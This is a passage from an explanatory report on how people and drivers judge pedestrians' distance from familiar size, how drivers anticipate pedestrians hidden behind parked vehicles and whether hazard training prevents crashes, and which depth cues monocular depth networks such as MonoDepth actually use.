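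This is good evidence against a fast, automatic effect as strong as the earlier studies implied, but weaker evidence against a slow or small one. Mischenko and colleagues acknowledge that people may need longer to retrieve a remembered size, and they assumed from earlier research that people can recognise the coins in such short views. They also calculated a 91% chance of detecting the expected effect, assuming that people perceive the depth between two coins directly. The chance falls to 60% if people instead perceive each coin's distance separately and compare the two.

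The experiment is also limited because it asked people to rank the coins by distance. Someone might see a single coin at roughly the right distance and still be unable to rank three coins whose real widths differ by less than 30%. An adult 1.7 m tall is 42% taller than a child of 1.2 m, so the difference that matters to a driver is larger than any in the experiment. Smeets and colleagues also suggest that the effect of familiar size may disappear when people compare objects directly, as the participants did here.

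### Infants and unfamiliar cubes

Infants are useful in this dispute because they are unlikely to work out distances by conscious reasoning. In an earlier study, seven-month-olds reached more often for larger-than-life photographs of faces than for small ones, as if the large faces were nearer. But infants may be born with some knowledge of faces, so Granrud and colleagues used wooden toys that the infants had never seen.

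Each infant played for about ten minutes with two toys, one 14 cm long and the other 7 cm. The experimenters then replaced the small toy with a large copy and presented the two toys side by side, about 25 cm away. An infant who remembered the sizes should see the copy as nearer, because the small toy would have to be close to look that large. Infants of this age tend to reach for the nearer of two objects, so an infant who remembered should tend to reach for the copy.

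With one eye covered, 18 seven-month-olds reached first for the enlarged toy on 60.5% of trials. Another 18 who used both eyes did so on 47.5%, which did not differ reliably from 50%. Seeing with both eyes gives good evidence that the toys are equally far away. If the infants had simply preferred the enlarged toy, or found it more novel, they should have reached for it in both conditions. Five-month-olds with one eye covered showed no preference.

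Gogel suggested that the infants may instead have noticed that the toy was larger than they remembered and associated looking large with being within reach, even though they perceived both toys as equally far away. Granrud and colleagues find this implausible because infants would have to ignore the distances they perceived. Even if Granrud and colleagues are right, the effect may be small. Adults who handled similar toys for a minute and then looked with one eye judged the enlarged toy to be only 2.2 cm nearer on average. If they had relied entirely on familiar size, they would have judged it to be 25 cm nearer.

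Adults can also learn what size to expect during an experiment. In *Judging an unfamiliar object's distance from its retinal image size*, Sousa, Brenner and Smeets (2011) asked 12 people to point with an unseen finger at virtual cubes in the dark. The cubes were 1.0 or 1.2 cm wide in one session and 3.0 or 3.6 cm wide in another. A third session mixed these with other cubes, and widths ranged from 0.5 to 5 cm.

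Most people pointed farther away for a smaller cube at the same position. In the sessions with similar cubes, a 20% difference in width changed where they pointed by an average of 2.3 cm. If people had relied on image size alone, the change would have been 9.2 cm, so they gave image size a weight of about 25%. In the mixed session the weight was 12%, so people had learned both the typical size of the cubes and how much to rely on it.

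Pointing does not fully answer the Hochbergs' objection, because people can point to where they think something is rather than where it looks to be. But it is hard to believe that participants consciously decided to halve the weight they gave image size when the cubes varied more in size. A driver who made the same adjustment would rely less on familiar size near a school, where pedestrians' heights vary widely, than in a business district full of adults.

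### Can knowledge change what people see?

The debate over familiar size is part of a wider dispute about whether beliefs, desires or emotions can change what people see. In 2016 the psychologists Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl reviewed experiments offered as evidence that they can, and argued that none was convincing. They said, among other criticisms, that researchers had mistaken changes in judgement for changes in perception, and had compared images that differed in brightness or other simple features. Mischenko and colleagues make the same criticisms of research on familiar size. Some commentators replied to Firestone and Scholl that seeing and judging are not separate enough to support such a sweeping conclusion, or that attention and memory are part of seeing.

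An effect of familiar size would not necessarily refute Firestone and Scholl. They accept that the visual system makes its own assumptions, such as that light comes from above. It might also store the sizes of objects where conscious beliefs can't affect them, which would be close to Helmholtz's unconscious inference. The effect would be harder to reconcile with James Gibson's view that the light from a scene is enough for perception, because the light reaching the infants carried no information that one toy was nearer. On the evidence so far, familiar size strongly affects what adults report but has at most a weak effect on what they see.

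### Mistaking a child for an adult

Suppose a child 1.2 m tall stands 30 m away and a driver takes the child for an adult 1.7 m tall. The implied distance is then

30 × 1.7 / 1.2 = 42.5 m

At 50 km/h, a driver who reacts in one second and brakes at 7 m/s² needs 27.7 m to stop. The driver has just enough room to stop before reaching the child but perceives almost 15 m to spare. If the driver starts to react only after travelling the overestimated 12.5 m, the car hits the child at about 43 km/h.

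Stewart, Cudworth and Lishman proposed in a 1993 paper in the journal *Perception* that drivers make this mistake. They distinguished two ways of judging the time to a collision. A driver can use the growth of the pedestrian's image, as in the calculation of tau, where the pedestrian's size cancels out. For the child at 30 m, this gives 2.2 seconds whether the driver sees a child or an adult. The driver can also divide perceived distance by perceived speed, which gives 3.1 seconds if the driver takes the child for an adult.

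Stewart and colleagues argued that drivers often have to use distance and speed because they need to act before the growth of the image helps much. But at 30 m and 50 km/h, the child's image grows in height by about 1.1 degrees per second, five times the slowest growth that adults in the Royal Holloway experiment could reliably detect when the image also drifted sideways. At 60 m it grows by only 0.27 degrees per second, barely above that limit, and the driver would judge the child to be 85 m away. The mistake is therefore more plausible at long range or in a brief glance than when a driver watches a child 30 m ahead.

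Stewart and colleagues supported their hypothesis with simulation tests. They also predicted how the error would appear in accident statistics, and the records matched. They concluded that correcting it might prevent over half of all child pedestrian accidents in Britain. The statistics only weakly support so large a claim, because an excess of child casualties could also arise from children having less experience of traffic or being easier to miss behind parked cars.

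The simulation results also need careful reading. Gray and Thornton (2001), in *Exploring the link between time to collision and representational momentum*, list Stewart and colleagues' work among studies in which people greatly underestimated the time to a collision, which is the safer error. If, for illustration, drivers usually underestimated the time by 30%, mistaking a child for an adult would multiply their estimate by 1.42 and bring it almost exactly to the true time. They would not overestimate the time, but they would lose the safety margin they have with adults.

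A later experiment found that drivers behaved worse towards children, but probably for a different reason. In *Young drivers' perception of adult and child pedestrians in potential street-crossing situations*, Abele, Haustein and Møller (2018) had 65 men aged 18 to 24 drive along a simulated Danish street. When the car was 50 m away, an adult or a child ran towards a ball on the far side of the road and stopped 2 m from the kerb. When the pedestrian was in full view, more drivers slowed down for the adult than for the child. When a parked car hid part of the run, the difference was in the same direction but could have been due to chance. However, drivers steered farther away from the child than from the adult.

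Drivers looked at the child as early as at the adult, so late detection does not explain their speed. Abele and colleagues also reject Stewart and colleagues' explanation, because parked cars gave the drivers a reference for the pedestrian's size. They suggest instead that drivers may have feared that a child would take slowing down as an invitation to cross. The clothes could also have mattered, since the child wore bright colours and the adult wore grey. Abele and colleagues mention another study in which drivers passing children underestimated their own speed. That error would lengthen a driver's estimate of the time to a collision even if the driver judged the distance correctly.

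### Why small objects seem to arrive later

People can misjudge when a small object will reach them even if they do not mistake it for something else. Patricia DeLucia reviews the evidence in *Effects of Size on Collision Perception and Implications for Perceptual Theory*. In her experiments, people watched a small nearby object and a large, more distant one approach. They reported that the large object would reach them first, although the small one would have arrived sooner, an error called the size-arrival effect. Tau gives the correct order, so people must also use other information, such as the rule of thumb that a larger image belongs to a nearer object.

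The effect may contribute to motorcycle accidents, because a motorcycle looks smaller than a car at the same distance. Petzoldt, Ngoc and Bogda note in *Time to Arrival Estimates, (Pedestrian) Gap Acceptance and the Size Arrival Effect* that road users accept smaller gaps in front of smaller vehicles. A child's smaller image could likewise make a driver overestimate the time available.

Knowing an object's real size can remove this bias. Hosking and Crassini (2003), in *Time-to-Collision (TTC) judgements with offsize objects*, simulated balls that approached from 25 m and vanished about 6 m away. When the smaller ball looked like a tennis ball and the larger one like a soccer ball, size did not affect people's estimates of arrival time. When both were plain black, people expected the larger one to arrive sooner. The difference grew when the textures were swapped, so that a tennis ball was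 as large as a soccer ball. At 25 m, this oversized tennis ball cast the same image as a real one about 7.6 m away.

Familiar size therefore helped people who saw objects of the expected size and misled people who saw objects of the wrong size. Similarly, it should help a driver who recognises a child but mislead one who takes the child for an adult. People's estimates of arrival time changed, but the experiment can't show whether the balls looked nearer or people only concluded that they were.

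### What a driver can gain from judgement alone

A driver who infers that a child is 30 m away has as much reason to brake as one to whom the child looks that far away. But inferring the distance takes time, and at 50 km/h the car covers 14 m every second. The coin experiments give no reason to expect familiar size to help much in a glance of 0.3 seconds. The driver benefits most from noticing the child early, while the child is still far ahead on the pavement.

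Familiar size is also unlikely to give the driver a precise distance. Most adults' heights are within about a tenth of the average, but the distance estimates in the nine pooled studies varied by about 35%. Some of that variation probably comes from how people use feet and metres, and the studies removed most other distance cues. Still, a driver cannot safely time a late stop using familiar size alone.

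Comparing familiar size with other cues is more useful. A driver can tell that a supposed adult is a child from the road surface at the figure's feet or, if a parked car hides the feet, from the height of the head against the horizon. The driver can then correct the mistake before deciding whether to brake.

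## How do drivers anticipate a pedestrian they cannot see?

Drivers can anticipate a hidden pedestrian by recognising the kind of place where people step out, watching the spot where a person would first appear, and going slowly enough to stop. Researchers call this skill hazard anticipation or hazard perception. Drivers need it because a second look, which can correct a misjudged distance to a visible pedestrian, cannot show them whether a child is standing in front of a parked van.

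The driver first has to notice a precursor, a visible sign that a hazard may follow. On the street by the school, the van and the school itself are both precursors. The driver then has to recall what tends to happen in such scenes, in this case a child crossing the road. The driver then knows to look at the van's far edge, where a child walking out in front of it would first appear. Next the driver judges how likely a collision is and how bad it would be, and finally slows down or steers farther from the van. Steering one metre farther away gives the driver an extra two-thirds of a second if the child walks at 1.5 m/s, and a car at 30 km/h travels 5.6 m in that time. *What happens when drivers face hazards on the road?* (Ventsislavova, Gugliotta and colleagues, 2016) divides the process similarly, into sensing a hazard, recognising it, locating it, projecting what it will do and deciding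 how to respond.

A collision does not show which step failed, and neither do some tests. Since 2002, learner drivers in the UK have had to pass a hazard perception test, in which they watch clips from a driver's viewpoint and press a button when they see a hazard developing. The earlier they press within a set period, the more points they earn, up to five. In *Hazard prediction discriminates between novice and experienced drivers*, Crundall objects that a learner who presses late may have seen the hazard late, taken a long time to judge it, or wanted more evidence before calling it dangerous. Someone who presses at the right moment for an unrelated reason can also score full points.

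Crundall therefore stopped the film just before the hazard, blacked out the screen and asked what would happen next. The blackout matters because novices in earlier research did as well as experienced drivers when the last frame stayed on the screen, presumably since they had time to search it for clues.

### Hazards predicted from people and from places

Crundall distinguishes two kinds of hazard by their precursor, the cue a driver can use to predict them. In a "behavioural prediction" hazard, the precursor is the person who later becomes the danger. For example, a woman pushing a bicycle along the pavement glances over her shoulder and turns towards a crossing, so the driver can expect her to step out. In an "environmental prediction" hazard, the precursor is part of the surroundings, such as a high-sided van that could hide a pedestrian.

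Bayes' rule shows why the second kind should be harder. People look round more often when they are about to cross, so the woman's glance is new evidence that she will. The van provides no such evidence, so the driver has to rely on memory, and a beginner has few memories to draw on.

The experiment that compared the two kinds of hazard tested 15 novices, who were still learning or had held a full licence for less than a year, and 15 experienced drivers, who had held one for 3.4 years on average. Both groups were students with an average age of about 21, so age cannot explain the results. They watched 20 clips that stopped just before a hazard, ten of each kind, and ten clips without one. After each clip they said what the source of the hazard was, where it was and what would happen next. Experienced drivers scored 81.6% overall and novices 59.6%. Most of this gap came from the clips in which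 drivers had to predict the hazard from the surroundings. Novices did much worse on those clips than on the other kind, while experienced drivers did about equally well on both.

The test probably overestimates how well all the participants anticipate hazards on the road, because two-thirds of the clips contained a hazard and the questions prompted participants to name one. Drivers on an ordinary street get no such prompt, so someone who answers correctly in a laboratory may never think about what is about to happen while driving.

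Kahana-Levy, Shavitzky-Golkin and colleagues (2018), in *Facilitating hazard awareness skills among drivers regardless of age and experience*, gave participants less of a prompt. Participants pressed a button whenever they identified a hazard, and most of the films contained no hazards. In one film, a truck stood just before a crosswalk and nobody emerged. Thirteen of the 21 experienced drivers, who had driven for 12 years on average, responded to the truck, as did 7 of the 16 teenagers, who had a few months' experience. In another film, a pedestrian came out from behind a parked bus, and 20 of the experienced drivers and 14 of the teenagers responded.

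Everyone saw each of these films three times, and the number who responded to the truck hardly changed. The films gave viewers no sign that they had missed anything, and ordinary driving provides equally little feedback. If a child is behind the van 2 times in 100, a driver who ignores parked vans will usually pass without incident, and may drive for years without learning that the habit is dangerous.

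### Where drivers look beside a parked truck

The best-known experiments on hidden hazards put people in a real car surrounded by screens and track their eyes. *The Use of Eye Movements to Evaluate the Effects of Driver Age* (Pradhan, Hammel and colleagues, 2003) tested 24 people in each of three groups: new drivers aged 16 or 17 with at most six months' experience, experienced drivers aged 19 to 29, and experienced drivers aged 60 to 75. Each person drove through 16 risky scenes, with easy stretches in between. No danger appeared in any of them, because the researchers worried that a pedestrian who jumped out once would make drivers unusually alert for the rest of the session.

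The scene most like the van outside the school had a truck at the roadside just before a crosswalk. A careful driver would look past the truck's front edge for someone starting to cross. The table shows the share of each group that looked there, along with results from four other scenes.

| Scene | What counted as a safe response | New drivers, 16–17 | Experienced, 19–29 | Experienced, 60–75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
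| Truck parked before a crosswalk | Looking past its front edge | 9.5% | 28.6% | 57.1% |
| Truck in the next lane, waiting to turn left | Looking past its edge for oncoming traffic | 4.5% | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Oncoming truck, waiting to turn left | Looking past its edge for traffic behind it | 13.6% | 35.0% | 70.0% |
| Crosswalk beside a high hedge that hides the pavement | Stopping at the line before the crosswalk | 45.5% | 59.1% | 95.7% |
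| Visible pedestrian about to cross as the car ahead turns right | Looking at the pedestrian | 42.9% | 52.4% | 89.5% |

With so few drivers, most individual differences are uncertain. At the parked truck, only the gap between the new drivers and the oldest group was statistically significant. But the groups were in the same order in every row. *Comparison of Trained and Untrained Novice Drivers' Gaze Behavior*, by Pradhan, Pollatsek and Fisher, summarises the complete results. New drivers showed that they recognised the risk 35.1% of the time, the 19-to-29-year-olds 50.3% and the oldest group 66.2%. All three differences were significant.

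Each group also looked at the visible pedestrian more often than it looked past any of the trucks. This fits Crundall's distinction, although the scenes differed in other ways. The trucks were large and in plain view, so drivers who did not look past them had probably seen them without thinking about what they might hide.

Pradhan and colleagues considered whether new drivers know about the danger but are too busy controlling the car to respond to it. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because in a later study thousands of newly licensed Californians identified an average of only two hidden hazards in nine scenes while at a computer with nothing to steer.

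### Slow to look or slow to judge?

In *The development of hazard perception* (2009), Huestegge, Skottke and colleagues in Germany measured looking and judging separately. They showed 90 photographs of traffic to 20 drivers averaging five years' experience and 20 averaging nine months, some of whom were still taking lessons. Each picture appeared for two seconds, and participants pressed a key if they would brake or slow down. An eye tracker recorded when they first looked at the hazard.

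The inexperienced drivers looked at the hazard about as soon as the experienced ones, but then took longer to press the key. The two groups chose to brake for about the same share of the pictures, so they seem to have agreed about which scenes were dangerous. Huestegge and colleagues conclude that experience speeds up the evaluation of a hazard more than the search for it.

That seems to contradict the simulator results, in which new drivers often never looked at the critical place. In *Detection or Appraisal*, Malone and Brünken note the same conflict between Huestegge and colleagues' result and other eye-tracking research. The most likely explanation is that the photographs showed hazards anyone might look at, such as pedestrians, children playing and brake lights, whereas drivers look at the empty road in front of a truck only if they expect a person there. If so, inexperienced drivers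 are slow to evaluate visible hazards and often do not look for hidden ones.

Novice drivers also have difficulty predicting what a hazard will do. In *An online hazard prediction test demonstrates differences*, drivers first decided whether a clip contained a hazard and then chose one of four ways the scene might develop. Novices were poor at choosing the outcome even when they had correctly decided that there was a hazard.

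In another of Crundall's experiments, 21 novices and 21 more experienced drivers watched clips that stopped at different points. The average score was 88.1% when a clip ended just before the hazard, but 56.9% when it ended about 1.25 seconds earlier, as the precursor first came into view. A car at 50 km/h travels 17 m in 1.25 seconds, so a driver who waits for the clearer evidence loses much of the distance needed for stopping. Experienced drivers scored higher wherever the clips stopped, averaging 79.9% overall against 69.5% for novices, but the novices were just as confident in their answers.

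In his doctoral thesis, *Hazard anticipation of young novice drivers* (2011), Willem Vlakveld of SWOV, the Dutch road safety research institute, asks whether young drivers predict badly or accept more risk, perhaps because they do not "feel" it. Drivers can answer Crundall's question about what happens next without judging how dangerous the event is, so the novices' lower scores are evidence that they predict badly. The same drivers may also accept more risk.

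The Association for Psychological Science's *Experienced Drivers Keep Their Eyes on the Road Differently* describes a meta-analysis in which Chloe Robbins and Peter Chapman combined 18 eye-tracking studies of 318 novices and 320 experienced drivers. Experienced drivers searched farther to the sides, but the groups did not reliably differ in how long they looked at things, how many things they looked at, or how widely they searched vertically. A wider search makes a driver more likely to look at the edge of a van, but it does not show that the driver expects someone to be there.

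### What a glance proves

Most of these studies treat a look at the right place as a sign that the driver anticipated the danger. *Attentional Control in Young Drivers* (Yahoodik, 2020) explains the usual scoring. Researchers choose a target zone, such as the front corner of a parked truck, and a launch zone, the stretch of road from which a driver ought to check it. Drivers score one for a scene if they look at the target zone while passing through the launch zone, and zero otherwise.

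Drivers can look toward a hidden danger by chance. In Pradhan, Pollatsek and Fisher's experiment, untrained novices looked to the right in 37.1% of the scenes where a hidden danger lay on that side, but also in 18.2% of comparable stretches with no particular danger. About half of their glances toward the hidden danger might therefore have happened anyway.

Drivers can also be aware of something without looking directly at it. In an earlier simulator study, Crundall and his colleagues found that even driving instructors were late to look at precursors such as parked vehicles. Crundall suggests that they had already noticed the vehicle in their peripheral vision. A pedestrian on the pavement may step out at any time, so drivers need to check repeatedly, but someone hidden behind a van becomes a danger only when the car is close.

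The people who score the recordings introduce another uncertainty. In *Effects of Inaccurate Gaze Behavior on Young Drivers' Hazard Anticipation*, Yahoodik, Hatfield and colleagues gave 36 young drivers a course on hidden hazards. A third then watched a film of the test route with a marker showing where an expert had looked. Another third watched the same kind of film with the gaze of a novice who had missed every hazard, and the rest saw no film. In the simulator, drivers looked correctly in 77% of scenes after the expert film, 43% after the novice film and 60% after no film. An earlier analysis had suggested that the expert film improved on the course alone, but the evidence for that benefit disappeared when new raters scored the same recordings.

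Drivers can also make a more dangerous mistake, called a looked-but-failed-to-see error, in which they look directly at another road user but do not register them. These errors may explain some of the motorcycles that drivers did not report in the crossroads experiments by Robbins, Allen and colleagues, although the drivers may have noticed them and then forgotten.

Expectation may contribute to such errors. Suppose a quick glance leaves a vague impression that is five times as likely if a motorcycle is coming as if the road is empty. By Bayes' rule, a driver who expects a motorcycle at one junction in five should now put the chance of one at 56%. A driver who expects one at only one junction in a hundred should put it at about 5%. A 5% chance is still far too high to pull out safely, but if the driver perceives only the most probable scene, the road will seem empty. Knowledge that helps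 drivers look for common dangers can therefore also make them miss rare ones. Drivers may also miss motorcycles because they are small.

Looking at a hazard without seeing it may be a small part of the problem. Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Did you look at the moose?*, showed eight drivers 262 dashcam videos of near-collisions and asked whether the hazard was on the left or the right. When drivers answered incorrectly, they had usually looked too late or not at all. Looking without seeing was relatively rare. But these drivers were searching for hazards and knew every video contained one, which should make it easier to register what they looked at.

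### Keeping track of someone who has walked behind a van

A driver who has seen someone walk behind a van can estimate where that person is now, but the estimate soon becomes imprecise. A person walking at 1.8 m/s passes a five-metre van in 2.8 seconds, while one walking at 1 m/s takes five seconds. A driver approaching at 30 km/h travels 18 m in the 2.2 seconds between those times. It is therefore safer to assume that the person is about to emerge than to predict exactly when.

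In *Hazard Perception and Distraction in Novice Drivers*, Pradhan, Simons-Morton and colleagues tested whether drivers look for a hidden pedestrian. On a closed test track in Virginia, 42 newly licensed teenagers, and one parent of each, drove towards a van parked on the hard shoulder. A man dressed as a maintenance worker stood behind it. As the car approached, he closed the rear doors and walked along the side of the van away from the road. He then crossed in front of the van as the car passed, without stepping into the road. Meanwhile, the drivers had to watch the odometer and call out whenever its last digit was 3, 6 or 9.

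Only 11.4% of the teenagers looked for the worker as they passed, and 19.4% showed any sign of caution. When they returned a year later, 37.1% looked for him and 50.0% showed caution. In a similar scene where they were texting, the share that looked rose from 15.4% to 33.3%, but that increase could be due to chance.

The teenagers may have improved because they had driven for a year, but they had also seen the same van before. Some of the parents' results suggest that this familiarity mattered. In the texting scene, 15% of the parents showed caution the first time and 49% the second, and another year of driving can hardly explain that increase in people who had already driven for decades.

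Drivers did worst when they were listening to traffic reports on a hand-held phone and the van hid a large stuffed dog. A year after their first session, none of the teenagers looked at the dog, and only 9.1% of the parents did. Pradhan and colleagues suggest that drivers on the phone feel they are still monitoring the road because their eyes are on it. The drivers knew they were on a closed track and had no reason to expect a dog, so they would probably miss one less often on a residential street.

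### From looking to slowing

Looking in the right place helps only if the car is going slowly enough for the driver to act on what they see. At 50 km/h a car needs almost 28 m to stop, so a driver who looks past the front of a truck 8 m away and sees someone step out will hit them.

There is much less evidence about slowing than about looking. Pradhan, Hammel and colleagues used a simulator that recorded the car's speed 60 times a second, but their published measures of car control describe whether drivers stopped. At the crosswalk beside the hedge, 59.1% of the experienced drivers aged 19 to 29 stopped at the line. The others drove over the crosswalk and stopped only at the junction. Pradhan and colleagues also cite an earlier test of the scene with a truck waiting to turn left. None of the untrained young drivers braked as they passed the truck, and only 30% did after a computer course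 in risk awareness.

The drivers on the Virginia track also approached a junction where the traffic lights were off and a parked van hid a stop sign until they were about 15 m from it. With a one-second reaction and hard braking, a car can stop within 15 m only if it is going about 33 km/h or slower, so anyone going faster had to slow down before seeing the sign to stop in time. Of the new drivers, 27.8% stopped, and a year later 58.3% did.

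Drivers can also notice a danger in time and still not slow down, as some of the young men in Abele and colleagues' simulator did when a child ran towards the road. None of these experiments shows how fast ordinary drivers pass a parked van, and that speed determines whether they could stop for a child.

Anyone who compares a machine with a human driver therefore has to specify which human, such as the average experienced driver or the careful experienced driver, who checks the hidden space and slows down enough to stop if someone appears. The average driver falls well short of that standard. Even if everyone who looked past the front of the parked truck had also slowed down, fewer than three in ten of the 19-to-29-year-olds and fewer than six in ten of the oldest group would have counted as careful.

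The oldest drivers looked for hidden dangers most often, but drivers of their age had almost the same rate of fatal crashes as drivers aged 20 to 25. Pradhan and colleagues suggest that older drivers' caution makes up for poorer sight and slower reactions. For example, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react must drive at about 24 km/h to stop in the same distance as a driver who reacts in one second at 30 km/h.

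Conversely, the average driver can skip these precautions and still rarely hit anyone, because there is usually nobody behind the van. A machine that takes no precautions could therefore match the average driver's collision record over a few thousand kilometres. To find out whether it matches a careful driver, researchers have to examine how it approaches places where someone might be hidden, including when nobody is there.

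### Do tests and training prevent crashes?

Poor searching seems to cause many crashes among young drivers. Pradhan, Pollatsek and Fisher cite a review of 2,000 police reports on crashes involving drivers aged 16 to 19. In 43% of the crashes, the reviewers inferred that the driver had failed to search the road properly. Speeds above 70 mph (113 km/h) were a factor in only 1% of the crashes involving 16- and 17-year-olds.

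Scores on hazard perception tests are also related to crashes. According to NHTSA, the US road safety agency, one study found that new drivers who failed such a test when they got their licence were more likely to crash during the following year. In another, scores on a hazard prediction test were correlated with the crashes drivers reported. But people who do well on these tests may also be more attentive or cautious in general. Teaching anticipation to some drivers and not to others is a better way to test whether anticipation itself prevents crashes.

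The most thoroughly studied course is Risk Awareness and Perception Training (RAPT), which takes 30 to 45 minutes on a computer. In an early version, trainees saw an overhead plan of each scene, dragged yellow ovals onto places that could hide something important, and put red circles on the areas they should keep watching. For the truck before the crosswalk, the oval belonged in front of the truck and the circle just beside its front edge. The program then explained what the driver could not see and who might be there. Later versions added photographs from the driver's seat, and trainees clicked where they would look.

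The course changes where people look. In Pradhan and colleagues' experiment, 11 trained novices looked at the critical area in 53.2% of risky scenes, compared with 29.6% for 11 untrained novices. On stretches without a hidden danger, the trained group looked to the right only slightly more often than the untrained group, so they had learned more than a general habit of looking around. Yahoodik, Hatfield and colleagues cite a follow-up in which the effect was still present six months later, when trained drivers anticipated 61.9% of hidden threats and untrained drivers 37.7%.

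Vlakveld also developed a training course, and the University of Groningen's *Short course enables novice drivers to anticipate traffic hazards* (2011) proposed offering it alongside ordinary driving lessons if its effects proved lasting. Crundall points out that Vlakveld and his colleagues judged their simulator training by whether it made people look in the right places, which leaves open whether they then drove more safely. Much of this research has the same limitation. NHTSA describes a 2015 review of 19 studies of such courses. Young drivers' skills improved in all 19 studies, but none examined crashes.

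Thomas, Rilea and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of the Safety Benefits of the Risk Awareness and Perception Training*, examined whether the course reduced crashes. They recruited 5,251 drivers aged 16 to 18 who had just passed their driving test at six licensing offices in California. Each office alternated weekly between giving new drivers the full course and giving them only its initial test. Trained drivers improved from identifying 2.0 of the nine hazards to 6.8, but the course had no significant overall effect on crashes over the next 12 months.

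Trained males had about 23.7% fewer crashes than untrained males, a statistically significant difference. Trained females had 10.7% more crashes than untrained females, but this could easily be due to chance. Thomas and colleagues had planned to compare the sexes, but they could not explain why the results differed. Even among males, trained 16-year-olds crashed slightly more often than untrained ones. If better anticipation had protected the trained males, drivers who scored better on the hazard questions should have had fewer crashes, but they did not.

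A Dutch programme had a similarly disappointing result. According to *Training for the unexpected*, learners who took its simulator-based course looked around more effectively at junctions, needed fewer hours of on-road lessons and passed the driving exam in fewer attempts. But once they were driving alone, they had about as many accidents as drivers who had not taken the course.

Crash totals are a crude measure of this skill, though. At the rates Thomas and colleagues recorded, their drivers had between 400 and 500 crashes in the year, and too few of these caused injuries to analyze separately. A car that hits a pedestrian usually injures them, so very few of the crashes can have involved someone stepping out from behind a parked vehicle. The course could have halved such collisions without noticeably changing the total.

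## Which depth cues do neural networks use, and do they err as people do?

A depth-estimating network assigns a distance to every pixel in a single photograph. It could learn how tall people are and use that familiar size to work out their distance, or it could learn that things whose bases are lower in the picture are nearer. Both rules give similar answers on an ordinary street, so a high score on pictures of such streets can't show which rule the network has learned.

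### Four ways to train a depth network

The most direct method is to train the network on distances measured by lidar or a depth camera. Liu and colleagues credit the breakthrough to David Eigen and his colleagues, who trained such a network on indoor and driving scenes in 2014. Because the measurements are in metres, a network could learn from them how large cars and people really are. But if every image comes from the same car, the camera's height and angle hardly vary, and the network can use them to estimate distance in metres without learning anything about objects.

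Engineers can also train on stereo pairs, which are photographs taken at the same moment by two cameras side by side. The network sees only the left image and predicts how far each pixel has to shift sideways to produce the right one. This shift, called the disparity, is

disparity = f × B / Z

where B is the gap between the cameras, Z is the distance to the object and f is the focal length, the camera property that sets how large an object at a given distance appears. Suppose f is 720 pixels and the cameras are 54 cm apart. The child 12 m away then shifts by 32 pixels and the adult 18 m away by 22. Software shifts the pixels of the left image by the predicted amounts and compares the result with the real right image, and training reduces the difference. Nobody has to measure a distance, and the known gap between the cameras still fixes the scale in metres. Since the network never sees the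 right image, it has to find something in the left one that reveals distance.

Training on ordinary video works similarly. One network estimates depth, another estimates how the camera moved between frames, and their estimates are used together to predict one frame from another. Video alone does not give distances in metres, because a street twice as large, filmed from a car going twice as fast, would look the same. The method also assumes that the scene stands still. A car ahead that travels at the camera's speed keeps the same size and place in the picture, as something extremely far away would, so a network could learn to greatly overestimate the distance to cars ahead. Monodepth2, a network trained this way, reduces the problem by leaving such pixels out when the predicted frame is compared with the real one.

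The largest networks learn from many collections at once. These are hard to combine because some give depth in metres, some only up to an unknown scale, and some as disparity. A network called MiDaS got round this by finding, for each image, the scale s and shift t that bring its output closest to the true depth, and penalising only the error that remains:

loss = smallest average of |s × output + t − true depth| over all s and t

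Depth Anything, a later network, learned from 1.5 million images with known depth and 62 million whose depth other networks had estimated. For the second version, the developers trained the network that makes these estimates on computer-generated scenes, where the depth is exact.

A fixed rule about vertical position is less reliable across pictures from so many cameras, so recognising objects and their relative sizes should help more. For example, a car is longer than a bicycle, and an adult is taller than a child. But this kind of training does not penalise a network for making a whole scene twice its real size, so learning a person's height in metres does little to improve the network's score.

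### Changing one cue at a time

To find out which cue a network uses, researchers can alter that cue and leave the others alone, as psychologists did to people with oversized playing cards. Van Dijk and de Croon (2019), in *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, did it to MonoDepth, a network that had learned from stereo pairs in the KITTI driving recordings. They expected only familiar size and vertical position to be of much use for judging the distance of obstacles in these images. With pixels in place of angles, the formulas for these two cues become

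Z = f × H / h

Z = f × Y / y

where H is the object's true height, h is its height in the image, Y is the camera's height above a flat road, and y is how far below the horizon the object's base appears. Suppose again that f is 720 pixels, and that the camera is 1.65 m above the road. The feet of the child 12 m away are then 99 pixels below the horizon and those of the adult 18 m away are 66 pixels below it, so a network can tell the two distances apart although the figures are equally tall in the image.

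Van Dijk and de Croon cut cars out of some images and pasted them into empty lanes in others, at simulated distances from one to three times the original. In one set of images, the pasted car both shrank and moved up towards the horizon, as a real car would. In a second set it moved but stayed the same size, and in a third it shrank but stayed in the same place. They then recorded MonoDepth's distance estimate for a flat patch around the car's lights.

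When both cues changed, the estimates stayed close to the correct distance. When only the position changed, MonoDepth's estimates still followed the distance but were slightly too long and more scattered. When only the size changed, the estimated distance stayed the same, even for a car a third as large as before. Although MonoDepth was trained on thousands of street scenes full of cars, it made almost no use of their apparent size. The people who pointed at unfamiliar cubes in the dark, by comparison, gave image size some weight.

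Vertical position works well as a depth cue in KITTI because the roads are mostly flat and the camera is fixed to the car. It also works for objects that were not in the network's training data. When van Dijk and de Croon pasted a plain black triangle onto the road, MonoDepth detected it and seemed to use its lowest point to estimate its distance.

### Where vertical position fails

The rule depends on knowing where the horizon is, and the horizon moves up and down in the image as a car pitches on its suspension. MonoDepth only partly corrected for this movement. When the true horizon in the KITTI images moved by 10 pixels, the horizon implied by the network's estimate of the road surface moved by only about 6. When van Dijk and de Croon imitated larger tilts by cropping the images higher or lower, the implied horizon moved by about 7 pixels for every 10. MonoDepth also underestimated sideways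 tilt.

With the camera described above, the base of an obstacle 60 m away is 20 pixels below the horizon. If 4 pixels of tilt remain uncorrected, the network will estimate the distance as about 75 m if the car's nose has dipped, or 50 m if it has risen. Braking makes the nose dip, so the network would overestimate distances while the car is stopping. The volunteers who wore prisms recalibrated within 20 minutes, whereas a trained network's weights stay the same unless engineers retrain it.

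The rule also requires the network to find the point where an object touches the ground. Van Dijk and de Croon pasted a fridge and a dog onto the road, and MonoDepth's depth map showed flat road in their place. When the researchers added a dark shadow underneath, both objects appeared, although the fridge showed only up to the gap between its doors. Nearly every car in KITTI has a dark shadow beneath it, and MonoDepth had come to depend on that strong lower edge. It reconstructed almost a whole car from the bottom and side edges alone. Without the bottom edge, it showed two thin objects where the sides of the car had been.

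Colour mattered much less. MonoDepth's average error was 12.4% of the true distance on normal images and 13.0% on black-and-white ones. It rose to 24.4% when each kind of object was shown in a single flat colour, which removed the contrasts within it.

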